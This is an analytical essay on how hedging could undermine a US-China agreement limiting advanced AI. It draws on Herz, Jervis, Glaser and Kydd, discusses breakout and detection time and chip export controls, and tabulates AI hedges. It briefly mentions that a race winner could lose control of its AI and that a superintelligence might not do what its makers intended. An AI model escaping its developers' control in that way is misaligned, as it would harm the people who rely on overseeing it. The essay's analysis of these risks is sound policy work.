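# How hedging against a rival's AI breakout could undo an AI agreement: the security dilemma, spiral and deterrence models

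## What an AI agreement restrains and why states would hedge

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, though neither wants to attack. Scholars developed the idea to explain wars and arms races, but it is also relevant to proposals for an agreement between the United States and China to limit advanced artificial intelligence. Suppose the two governments sign such an agreement and both intend to keep it. Neither can be sure of the other's intentions, and each knows that a partner who secretly broke the agreement might gain a lead too large to close. So each hedges, perhaps by keeping a few data centres that it could switch to forbidden work, or a group of researchers who stay in practice. Each then discovers the other's hedge and has to decide what it means.

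A hedge is a capability that a state keeps in case the agreement fails, whether or not the agreement permits it. A hedge might stabilize the agreement, because a partner that expects a quick response has less to gain from cheating. It might also look like the start of a breakout and push the partner to arm or leave the agreement. International relations theory has a model for each possibility. In the deterrence model, weakness encourages an aggressive state. In the spiral model, arming frightens a state that seeks only security and makes it arm in turn.

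### What a deal would limit

Developers train a modern AI system by running an enormous computation that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. More computing power, or compute, has generally produced better models. Compute comes from specialised chips that are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so it is the obvious thing to restrict. A treaty could cap the computation used in any one training run, or the number of advanced chips that any company may hold. It could instead set a level of ability that no model may exceed, or freeze every developer at the level it had reached on the day of signing.

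The supply of new chips is unusually easy to monitor because a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones. It makes about 60 of them a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, with optics from one German supplier, Carl Zeiss. Inspectors who tracked those machines would know roughly how many advanced chips the world could add, but much less about the large stock that companies and governments already own, which nobody monitors well.

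Limits on compute also weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. Some proposals would therefore also ban certain research, especially on more efficient training. One is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. A research ban would be the hardest restriction to enforce, because a better training method may exist only in the heads of a few people, whereas satellite images and power consumption can reveal a large data centre.

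### Why states fear a rival's head start

The fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and how quickly it might arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI could speed up its own development. AI systems already do much of the engineering of new ones. If they come to do most of the research too, each generation could shorten the wait for the next, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. During such a period, a state's small lead might grow into a decisive one.

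Analysts disagree about what it could do with that lead. Some cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that very advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. Others worry about new biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other sceptics expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it confers much advantage, and point out that even brilliant designs must still go through procurement and manufacturing.

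The sceptics may well be right, but an agreement has to hold even if governments believe otherwise. As Rendall and colleagues note, unjustified worries about a first strike could still make states quick to use force in a crisis. AI also makes such worries hard to settle. An intelligence service can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI ability are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to, so two governments looking at the same evidence may disagree about who is ahead. Official statements in Washington already reflect a belief in a large first-mover advantage, the gain from reaching a decisive AI capability before one's rival. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and President Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

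Both sides still have a reason to want restraint. Rendall and colleagues argue that the winner of an AI race might lose control of what it had built, a danger that earlier arms races lacked. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American sprint meant to beat China could instead prompt it to race.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

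No agreement between the two countries limits training, chips or research. They have only a plan to talk, an emergency channel and an understanding about military decisions, all dating from the autumn of 2026.

At preparatory talks in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips, the instrument that most directly affects what either side can train. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the summit closed, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November, and a bilateral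 channel for incidents.

The Chinese government confirmed both points in almost the same words, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two versions side by side. The one conspicuous difference is that the White House says "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI of any kind, while the Chinese text and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, use "AI". An American reference to a "super intelligence dialogue" therefore does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the strict sense.

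The channel's terms remain vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw some value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such exchanges would not restrain either state by themselves, though they could one day help a verification system.

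Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, but he insisted that competition for AI supremacy would go on (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the American chips it may still buy because it was building up its own supply. The two leaders are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

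A treaty that capped AI development would thus require far more than either government has offered. Both governments also already treat access to chips as a weapon.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in his 1950 article "Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma". He argued that because no government stands above states to protect them, each gathers power to protect itself. Even if no state wants war, the others cannot be certain what that power is for, so they gather more of their own.

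The British historian Herbert Butterfield independently reached much the same view in *History and Human Relations* (1951), where he called the situation an "absolute predicament and irreducible dilemma". His explanation was mainly psychological. A statesman feels his own fear vividly and knows that he means no harm, but he cannot feel the other side's fear of him, so he mistakes its precautions for hostility.

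Heavy cars are an everyday example of the security dilemma. A driver who buys a large, heavy car only to protect their family is safer in a collision but makes people in smaller cars less safe. Some of those people respond by buying heavier cars, which removes much of the first driver's advantage.

Missile defence is the military counterpart. A shield against nuclear missiles harms nobody by itself, but if two countries deter each other by threatening retaliation, a shield around one weakens the other's threat. The shielded country could in principle strike first and withstand the weakened retaliation. The unshielded country can restore its position by building more missiles, which leaves the shielded country facing a larger arsenal than before.

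Herz and Butterfield disagreed about how much the security dilemma explains. Butterfield thought it lay behind all wars, and traced it to fear and human sinfulness. Herz traced it to the absence of a higher authority and did not think it accounted for every war. The usual counterexample is the Second World War, because Nazi Germany was dangerous for its desire for conquest, not because its neighbours were armed. Likewise, the security dilemma describes the problem facing the parties to an AI agreement only if both would honour the deal when confident that the other would too. It does not describe the problem posed by a state that wants to dominate its rival.

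### Breakout time and detection time

Arms controllers express the danger of a permitted capability in terms of breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after deciding to break the agreement, to build what it forbids (here, an AI system). Detection time is how long a breakout would run before the other parties knew of it. They then have only the rest of the breakout time in which to respond. The agreement therefore protects its members only when *B* is greater than *D* + *R*, where *B* is breakout time, *D* is detection time and *R* is the time a response takes.

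The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers is the best-known use of the idea. It limited Iran's centrifuges, uranium stocks and enrichment to keep the country about one year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

A proposal from September 2026, published shortly before the Washington summit, would apply this design to AI and require a breakout time of at least two to three years. It would count as dangerous any AI that can either keep improving itself without human help or enable biological attacks on people. The period is longer because AI helps to build its own successor. A more capable model speeds up the research that leads to the next one, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60 to 80. A harmless model may therefore be too close to a dangerous one, and a treaty that permitted everything short of the danger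 line would leave inspectors almost no time.

Most of the work in enriching uranium comes early, and uranium at 20 per cent purity has already had roughly nine tenths of the work that weapons grade requires. The Iran deal allowed for this by holding Iran far below that level. The paper therefore draws too neat a contrast between AI and uranium when it says that each additional kilogram takes as much work as the last. AI does differ in that a strong model can help design a better model, whereas a stock of enriched uranium cannot help design a better centrifuge, and this makes the time remaining much harder to forecast.

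The remaining reason to aim for two to three years is uncertainty. The author wants confidence that the true figure is at least one year, since governments and institutions react slowly, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. The author chose these numbers by judgement, not from a model of AI progress, and concedes that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The author believes that, at present speed, fully self-improving AI is only one or two years off, so a freeze at today's frontier would miss the target. A treaty could make up the difference by allowing fewer chips or by ordering companies to destroy the weights of their strongest models. It would also need the power to tighten its limits later, for example if someone leaked a more efficient training method.

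A hedge that makes one side safer can leave the other exposed. In an example with invented figures, each side would need 36 months to break out, and the other would need 9 months to notice and another 24 to respond from a standing start. Both are narrowly safe, because noticing and responding would take 33 months in total. Washington is uneasy about the three-month margin, so it keeps a compute reserve, a stock of chips and data centres that it could quickly turn to forbidden training. The reserve makes Washington safer by cutting its response time to 12 months, but it also cuts the time Washington would need to break out, say to 24 months. Beijing still needs 33 months to notice and respond, so it is now nine months short, although nobody has trained a forbidden system.

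### Cheating, hedging and telling them apart

A state can hedge without cheating on an AI agreement, whether or not its rival can tell the difference. Discussions of such agreements often fail to separate cheating, hedging, and the rival's ability to distinguish them.

A state cheats if it violates the text of the agreement. If the treaty allows 100,000 chips and a state declares 100,000, it complies, even if half of them sit idle. Whether the state is hedging depends on why the idle chips are there. They may be insurance against a Chinese or American breakout, or they may belong to a cloud company that expects more customers in the spring. Whether a rival can tell depends on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can separate a defensive or civilian capability from an offensive one. That depends on what inspectors can see, and a state with nothing to hide may still be unable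 to prove it.

Each problem also needs a different remedy. Inspections and penalties address cheating, but they do little about a hedge that the rules allow. A treaty can reduce that problem only by allowing less hedging or by making the hedge less useful for attack. Poor distinguishability calls for better information, which more penalties would not provide.

The hardest case is a state that hedges by cheating. A government that wants the agreement to last but doubts its partner might keep a small secret team working on banned training methods, so that it would not start from nothing if the deal collapsed. This would violate the agreement even though the motive is defensive. Inspectors who uncovered the team would find the same kinds of people, code and chips as in the early months of a real attempt to break out.

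## The spiral and deterrence models, and which fits the United States and China

A government that discovered its partner's secret research team would have to guess the team's purpose. A threat would make a frightened partner more afraid, but anything milder might encourage a partner that was preparing to break out. The American political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this choice in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), when American policymakers were debating whether arms or conciliation would do more to restrain the Soviet Union. His spiral and deterrence models both explain how a state that wants peace can cause a war by choosing the wrong policy. They recommend opposite policies because they make opposite assumptions about the rival.

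### How each model works

The spiral model begins with two security seekers, which here means states that would each keep an agreement if confident that the other would too. One of them, unsure of its neighbour, arms or makes a threat because it believes strength will make the neighbour behave. The neighbour, which had no plans to attack, now feels less safe. It arms in turn, and may start to want things it did not want before, such as a buffer zone. The first state takes this for hostility, decides its first threat was too mild and makes a bigger one. Two states with only minor differences can reach war this way, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout based on Jervis's book. The remedy in this model is conciliation.

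The deterrence model begins with a greedy state, which wants more than security and would break an agreement to get it. A defender offers it a concession, hoping to satisfy it. The greedy state concludes that its threats worked, so it makes more threats and demands more. When the defender finally decides to resist, the greedy state no longer believes its warnings, pushes past what the defender will accept and starts a war. The model's remedy is for the defender to stand firm from the beginning.

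This second model assumes much more than the idea that threats can deter. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists its premises. The rival is highly expansionist and shares few interests with the defender. It sees concessions as weakness, and it treats a retreat on one issue as evidence about all the others. It also knows that the defender wants only to keep what it has, so the defender's weapons don't frighten it. Arming then costs money but carries no risk of provocation.

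The standard example of the spiral model is the outbreak of war in 1914. Germany began building a battle fleet in 1898, and Britain, which depended on food imported by sea, responded by building faster. German leaders came to see Britain's agreements with France and Russia as encirclement. In the crisis of July 1914, the belief that striking first would bring a major advantage made it hard for any government to wait.

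The standard case for the deterrence model is the 1930s. Britain and France did not resist when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and at Munich in 1938 they agreed to let him take part of Czechoslovakia. He took Prague the following March. Britain then promised to defend Poland, but Hitler doubted that Britain would fight, and he invaded in September.

Neither case fits its model well. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, suspects that Germany would have gone to war in 1914 even if it had known it would face Britain, France and Russia together. He also thinks war with Hitler was inevitable, because both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions peace would have required. A clearer British view of Hitler would have brought an earlier war on better terms. Historians still disagree about what Germany wanted in 1914. British officials disagreed about this at the time.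 Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote a memorandum on the German danger, and his former chief, Thomas Sanderson, wrote a rebuttal. Jervis says we still cannot be sure whether the view that guided British policy was right.

As Glaser points out, evidence that Germany wanted war would refute the spiral model only if a critic also showed that something other than insecurity made Germany want it.

### Why the wrong remedy backfires

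Suppose Washington discovers that China is keeping a compute reserve larger than any civilian use seems to need. An American crash programme could be sensible if China is greedy, but if China is a security seeker, the programme would give it a reason to race that it had lacked. Offering better terms could be sensible if China is a security seeker, but if China is greedy, the offer would give it time and suggest that Washington was afraid.

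For this reason, Jervis thought that most quarrels between hawks and doves were about the rival's intentions, even when they appeared to be about theory. People who agreed about the Soviet Union's aims would mostly have agreed about how to treat it. Domsalla, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, quotes two pieces of advice that Jervis drew from this. Anyone advocating a policy should say what behaviour would count against their view of the adversary, and should work out how the adversary would respond if that view were wrong.

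The MIT OpenCourseWare handout suggests that conceding to a strong state is riskier than conceding to a weak one, because the strong state is more likely to think its threats won the concession. A concession is also riskier when it adds to the rival's power, since the rival can then take things that were out of its reach. AI chips are an extreme case, because models trained on them help build better models. A concession on chips might reassure a frightened China, but it would be hard to take back if China turned out to be greedy.

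### Why peaceful states look hostile to each other

Jervis's explanation of spirals, like Butterfield's, is largely psychological. A government that knows it is peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it mistakes the rival's alarm for malice. The American official Richard Perle once argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, the country would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. Jervis uses this argument to illustrate the mistake, because it ignores the possibility that the buildup would alarm a peaceful Soviet Union.

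His other example is China's intervention in the Korean War. In 1950, as American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would step in to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still certain that they had given it no cause for alarm, so they wrongly attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

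Threats also attract more attention than restraint. A new weapon or a crisis makes news, but the withdrawal of Soviet troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression, Jervis notes. The problem would be worse with AI, because there is nothing to see when a company or government decides against a forbidden training run. Jervis concludes that states probably overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it. He is cautious about this, partly because scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations and so know little about how accurately states at peace perceive each other.

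Clearer thinking would not end the problem, because spirals can also occur between states that reason well, as Kydd (1997) showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*. In his model, each of two states is either greedy or a security seeker and does not know which the other is. Each has imperfect intelligence about the other but does not know what the other has concluded about it. They choose whether to build arms and whether to attack, and striking first brings an advantage. When a spiral occurs, trusting security seekers hold back, while fearful ones build arms, as greedy states do. A build-up is therefore evidence of greed, but far from proof.

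A simplified calculation shows why. Let *g* be the probability, before anyone builds, that the rival is greedy, and let *f* be the probability that a security seeker in its position would be fearful enough to build. If greedy states always build, then the probability that a rival seen building is greedy is

*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *f*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance that Washington is greedy. It thinks a greedy Washington would certainly build, and a security-seeking one would build with a probability of 50 per cent. If Beijing then sees Washington building, it should raise its estimate that Washington is greedy from 30 to 46 per cent. This reasoning is correct, but it leaves Beijing more afraid and more likely to build. Whether 46 per cent is enough to make Beijing leave an agreement depends on what it stands to lose, which models of trust express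 as a threshold.

The calculation also shows how Jervis's bias makes matters worse. If Beijing is sure that it looks harmless, it will underestimate how much it frightens Washington and set *f* too low. With *f* at 20 per cent instead of 50, the same build-up raises its estimate to 68 per cent. If Beijing instead knew that any security seeker in Washington's position would build, it would learn nothing from the build-up and its estimate would stay at 30 per cent. Two governments that understood how much they frightened each other would still worry about each other's weapons, but each new weapon would change their estimates less.

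Scholars disagree about what the term "spiral model" covers. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Another set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserves "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and calls the others tragic spirals. The distinction matters in practice because better communication can correct a misperception, but a tragic spiral continues until one side changes what it is building or finds a convincing way to show restraint.

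Kydd's model allows for the second of these, because a security seeker can sometimes reveal itself by not building. The states most likely to do this are weak ones and those that an arms race or a war would hurt most. The gesture has to carry enough risk that a greedy state wouldn't copy it, but not so much that a security seeker would be afraid to make it.

### States that are both greedy and afraid

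Jervis's two models describe a frightened state with modest aims and a confident state with large ones. Glaser's main addition was to treat fear and greed separately. A state may be insecure, greedy, both or neither, which gives four types of rival instead of two.

| Rival | Effect of a threat | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Secure security seeker | May create a fear that was not there | Avoid giving it a reason to arm |
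| Insecure security seeker (spiral model) | Adds to its fear and its arming | Reassure it |
| Secure greedy state (deterrence model) | Makes expansion look more costly | Stand firm |
| Insecure greedy state | Makes expansion look more costly, but adds a motive for it | Stand firm with forces that threaten it as little as possible |

Glaser thinks the last row is the most important case the older models missed. Such a state would exploit weakness, so pure conciliation is dangerous, but threats also strengthen one of its reasons for expanding. The defender needs to be able to stop an attack without being able to launch one. This policy also makes sense for a defender that cannot tell which of the two original models applies, since it limits the damage from guessing wrong. Whether a defender can carry it out depends partly on technology, which Jervis sorted into four situations in *Cooperation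 Under the Security Dilemma*.

Glaser also dropped the assumption that a rival state acts as a single mind. A threat may change the rival's policy by strengthening one faction against another, even if no official changes their opinion. An American chip embargo, for instance, could give more money and influence to people in China who already thought Washington was hostile, or to companies that profit from replacing American suppliers.

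One objection to the spiral model is that it underestimates how many states want more than security. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that scholars preoccupied with the security dilemma had neglected states that want more than they have. He reasoned that if every state wanted only security, none would have much to fear, so an arms race usually involves at least one greedy state. The objection applies even to 1914, the spiral model's standard example, since many historians attribute aggressive aims to the continental powers. Defenders of the model usually reply that states do not know which of their neighbours are greedy, so a few greedy states can make all the others look suspicious.

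Offensive realists, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe them, hold that states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions, so they compete even when none of them means harm. Their opponents think a peaceful state can nearly always find a signal that demands enough sacrifice to be believed but is still safe to send. Yoder and Haynes ran laboratory experiments to test Kydd's model because there was little empirical work on how states reassure each other. There is even less evidence for a treaty on a technology as new as advanced AI.

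Greed is also a matter of degree. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observes that nearly all states will improve their position when they can do so with little risk or sacrifice, and reserves the word "aggressive" for those that accept serious sacrifices and dangers to expand. For an AI treaty, how a state should be classified depends on its aims for AI. China wants control of Taiwan and so does not accept the status quo in every respect, but it might still keep an AI agreement if it thought an uncontrolled race was the greater danger. A state with no territorial ambitions could break the agreement to gain a permanent technological lead.

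### The American case for racing

American advocates of a race mostly reason from the deterrence model. The leading recommendation of the 2024 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a Manhattan Project-style programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as a capable person. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. The plan would make sense if China were already racing. If it were not, Beijing would have to decide how to interpret a public American commitment to reach AGI first.

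Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest argument for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also thought racing was safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, whereas a country in a close contest could not risk pausing. With such a lead, the United States could then bring other countries into an international safety regime on terms it had largely set.

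Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumes too much. For his plan to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want a safety regime once it had won. In their view, the Trump administration, which has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance", has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

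Which model fits depends largely on what China would do as it fell behind. Aschenbrenner expects it to agree to terms. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists this kind of expectation as a cause of spirals, because leaders often believe a threatened state will give in when it is more likely to resist. Jervis likewise thinks leading powers tend to underestimate how strongly others resist them. China might still give in if the American lead were overwhelming. The dangerous period would come earlier, when China could see the lead growing and still had time to counter it.

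Aschenbrenner's argument is more convincing about the value of a lead than about how to get one. If a race is already under way and no agreement is possible, it is better for the more careful competitor to be well ahead. But the same lead would be hard to reconcile with an AI agreement, because each side would need to know that the other could not suddenly leave it behind.

### Chip controls and China's response

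American policy has relied more on slowing China than on a government crash programme. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Officials described the controls as a defence against Chinese military modernisation. But a few weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

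Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, produced weaker versions for the Chinese market, and the department restricted those in October 2023. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed. The second Trump administration was less consistent. In 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, and then allowed them again. That December the president agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. The November 2026 rule on chips rented abroad tightened the controls again.

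China responded with export controls of its own and tried to become less vulnerable to American ones. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of memory chips to China, and suspended the ban during a trade truce in November 2025. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two phases combined.

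Chinese official documents from these years present the problem as vulnerability. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government opposed the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to obstruct AI development in other countries. In its October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in critical technologies, beginning with integrated circuits. The spiral model would predict these responses. A state that learns it can lose access to an essential input will try to make its own, and its rival may then see the effort as a bid for supremacy.

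The documents are also public statements, and the order of events doesn't fit the spiral model neatly. China created the chip fund in 2014. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Both came years before the controls of 2022, so American pressure cannot have started the Chinese effort, although it probably made it larger and more urgent. An American official could reasonably say that the 2017 plan was one reason for the controls, and a Chinese official could point out that the United States was far ahead in 2017 and that wanting to catch up is not a threat.

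Escalation between two states does not prove that the spiral model applies. Jervis's example is the United States and Japan, whose conflict worsened through the 1930s until Washington imposed an oil embargo in 1941 and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. He thinks the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, even though the pattern looks like a spiral. Japan was willing to risk defeat to dominate China, and the United States was willing to fight to prevent it.

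Jervis later described a "deep" security dilemma, in which two states would both be satisfied with security but cannot both have it, as when each feels safe only with the larger army. The chip dispute may be similar. If Washington feels safe only with as large a lead as possible, and Beijing feels safe only if the United States has no such lead, the rivalry could continue even if neither is greedy. Reassurance would not solve this problem, because either Washington would have to accept a smaller lead or Beijing would have to accept a large American one.

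### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in Beijing's public words or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who believes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost the entire story of a race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues also see the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced either.

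Other Chinese policies support their view. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which concentrates on getting AI into factories, public services and consumer products. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their strong models, so anyone can use them. If the Chinese government expected the next few models to decide the balance of world power, it would have good reason to stop these companies from publishing them.

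Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder has also named AGI as his goal. Both are businessmen, and a grand ambition helps to attract customers and engineers, but American companies talked the same way before their government took an interest. The chip programme matters more because, whatever its motive, it would give China the means to race later, and it has the government's full support.

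The greatest weakness in the case that China is showing restraint is that it relies on public evidence. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their claim to what China says and does openly. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and a Chinese version would be too. China may also be holding back because it lacks the chips to do otherwise. Kydd's argument about costly gestures implies that a state reveals little about its intentions by declining to do what it could not do anyway. Restraint would be much stronger evidence of China's intentions if it continued after China had enough chips for a serious attempt.

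China therefore seems most likely to be insecure about chips and either undecided about superintelligence or not revealing its intentions. The spiral model explains its chip policy fairly well. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say with confidence whether China would exploit a lead, so it may still be what Glaser calls an insecure greedy state. Beijing also has to judge whether the United States would exploit a lead, given a president's talk of winning and an official policy of dominance.

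### Would both countries have built AI anyway?

Both models assume that states arm in response to each other. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis looks back on his career and admits that this may be wrong. A state may arm because of its own economy and politics, and its leaders may cite the foreign threat to justify what they would have done anyway. AI is an obvious candidate for this explanation, since American and Chinese companies expect to make a lot of money from it.

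Timing alone cannot show whether rivalry or commercial demand caused a rise in Chinese investment after 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first chip controls, so Chinese companies discovered an enormous market for AI at almost the same time as they learned they might lose their suppliers. A jump in spending after a rival's announcement that had no effect on prices or demand would be stronger evidence that rivalry drives investment. A comparison with countries outside the rivalry would also help. If their companies invested at a similar rate, relative to the size of their markets, the rivalry would explain little of the investment.

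The kind of capacity that each country builds is better evidence. Companies make money by using their chips and selling access to their models, so they have no reason to keep a data centre idle for an emergency or to train a powerful model in secret. If governments paid for idle data centres or secret models, commerce would be a poor explanation. Subsidies for domestic chips are more ambiguous, because governments also subsidise industries to protect jobs.

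The best evidence so far is China's response when Washington relaxed its chip controls. By Bessent's account, China mostly passed up the best chips available in favour of its own. Giving up computing power now to avoid dependence later makes more sense as a security policy than as a business decision, since a purely commercial buyer would have taken the better chips. But this choice does not show whether China wants independence for safety or for an eventual breakout, because both would require independence.

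A slowdown by one country would be the most revealing test of which model fits. If the United States verifiably cut back its largest training runs and Chinese spending on comparable runs also fell, fear had probably been driving some of that spending. If Chinese companies kept spending as before, their motive was more likely profit. If the Chinese government used the slowdown to race ahead, the deterrence model would have been right. Neither country is likely to run this test deliberately, because the third result would be so damaging.

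Jervis argues that behaviour alone seldom shows whether a rivalry is a security dilemma. He says scholars of the Cold War had to look in the archives to learn whether leaders privately regretted the competition and whether fear of being exploited kept them from settling it. Historians may eventually have such records of the AI rivalry, but governments negotiating an agreement will have to rely on satellite images, purchase records and official statements. A profitable cloud industry can make all of these look alarming. A data centre that a company built only to serve its customers can still train a forbidden model, and a rival that counts it as a hedge may begin a spiral that neither government's AI policy caused.

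## What AI hedges look like to a rival

A rival might count a profitable data centre as a hedge. A state complying with an AI agreement might also store chips, protect its sites against attack or look for ways to disable the other side's data centres. Eight hedges seem most likely, and a rival has most to fear from those that cut the hedging state's own breakout time.

| Hedge | What it insures against | Does it shorten the holder's breakout time? | What a rival can observe | Innocent explanation |
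|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian data centres that the state could convert | A rival's breakout that needs a fast answer | Yes, greatly | Buildings, cooling and power use, but not the work inside | Paying customers |
| Idle chips | A sudden need to train, or a cut in supplies | Yes, once installed | Purchases and shipments, but little after that | Spare parts or expected demand |
| Chip factories | A long race or an embargo | Only over years | Construction and deliveries of machines | Jobs and independence from foreign suppliers |
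| Stored model weights | Having to start again from nothing | Yes | Almost nothing | Service to existing users, or safety tests |
| Standby research team | Loss of skills | Yes, by saving time on hiring and relearning | Job moves, and researchers who stop publishing | Safety research or permitted AI work |
| Accelerated programme just under the limit | Starting a race from far behind | Yes, greatly | Declared training runs and new products | Commercial competition |
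| Hardened sites | Air strikes or sabotage | No, but they make a breakout harder to stop | Tunnels, guards and air defences | Protection from thieves and terrorists |
| Means to sabotage a rival | A breakout that inspectors notice too late | No, but they lengthen the rival's | Little until someone discovers or uses them | Ordinary spying |

Some of the most useful hedges are also the hardest to see. A copy of a model's weights, for example, fits on a drive or two but could save months of training. The copy would be of little use without chips, and both would be less useful without people who know how to run a large training job, so a rival that found one of these would have reason to look for the others.

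### Jervis's four situations

In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether the means of attack look different from the means of defence. If defence has the advantage, a state can protect itself with forces too small to threaten anyone. If the means look different, a state that only wants security can buy only defensive weapons, and a neighbour that starts buying offensive ones gives warning of its plans.

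The worst case is when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look like defensive ones. Peaceful states then buy the same arms as aggressors and have a reason to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, at least in the minds of its leaders. If the weapons look alike but defence has the advantage, states still alarm each other but can safely react slowly. Jervis thought this was the situation in most periods of history.

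If attack is stronger than defence but offensive and defensive weapons look different, peaceful states need not frighten each other, though an aggressor may still win. The safest combination is a strong defence that nobody could mistake for preparation to attack. Jervis's example was two nuclear powers that each kept all their missiles on submarines the other could not find. Neither side's missiles could destroy the other's, so each could build as many as it liked without weakening its rival's ability to retaliate.

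Under an AI agreement, attack means breaking out, and defence means withstanding a rival's breakout or catching up. Attack has the advantage if a small lead would be decisive.

### Why a compute reserve is hard to classify

Jervis observed that a new transport route alarms a neighbour more if it has no commercial value, because then only an army would want it. By that test, a data centre busy serving customers is less alarming than an idle one. But companies can end up with idle chips because they order them long before they know how many customers they will have. Safety researchers also need many of the same chips, because they study how advanced models fail by running them and sometimes by training deliberately flawed ones.

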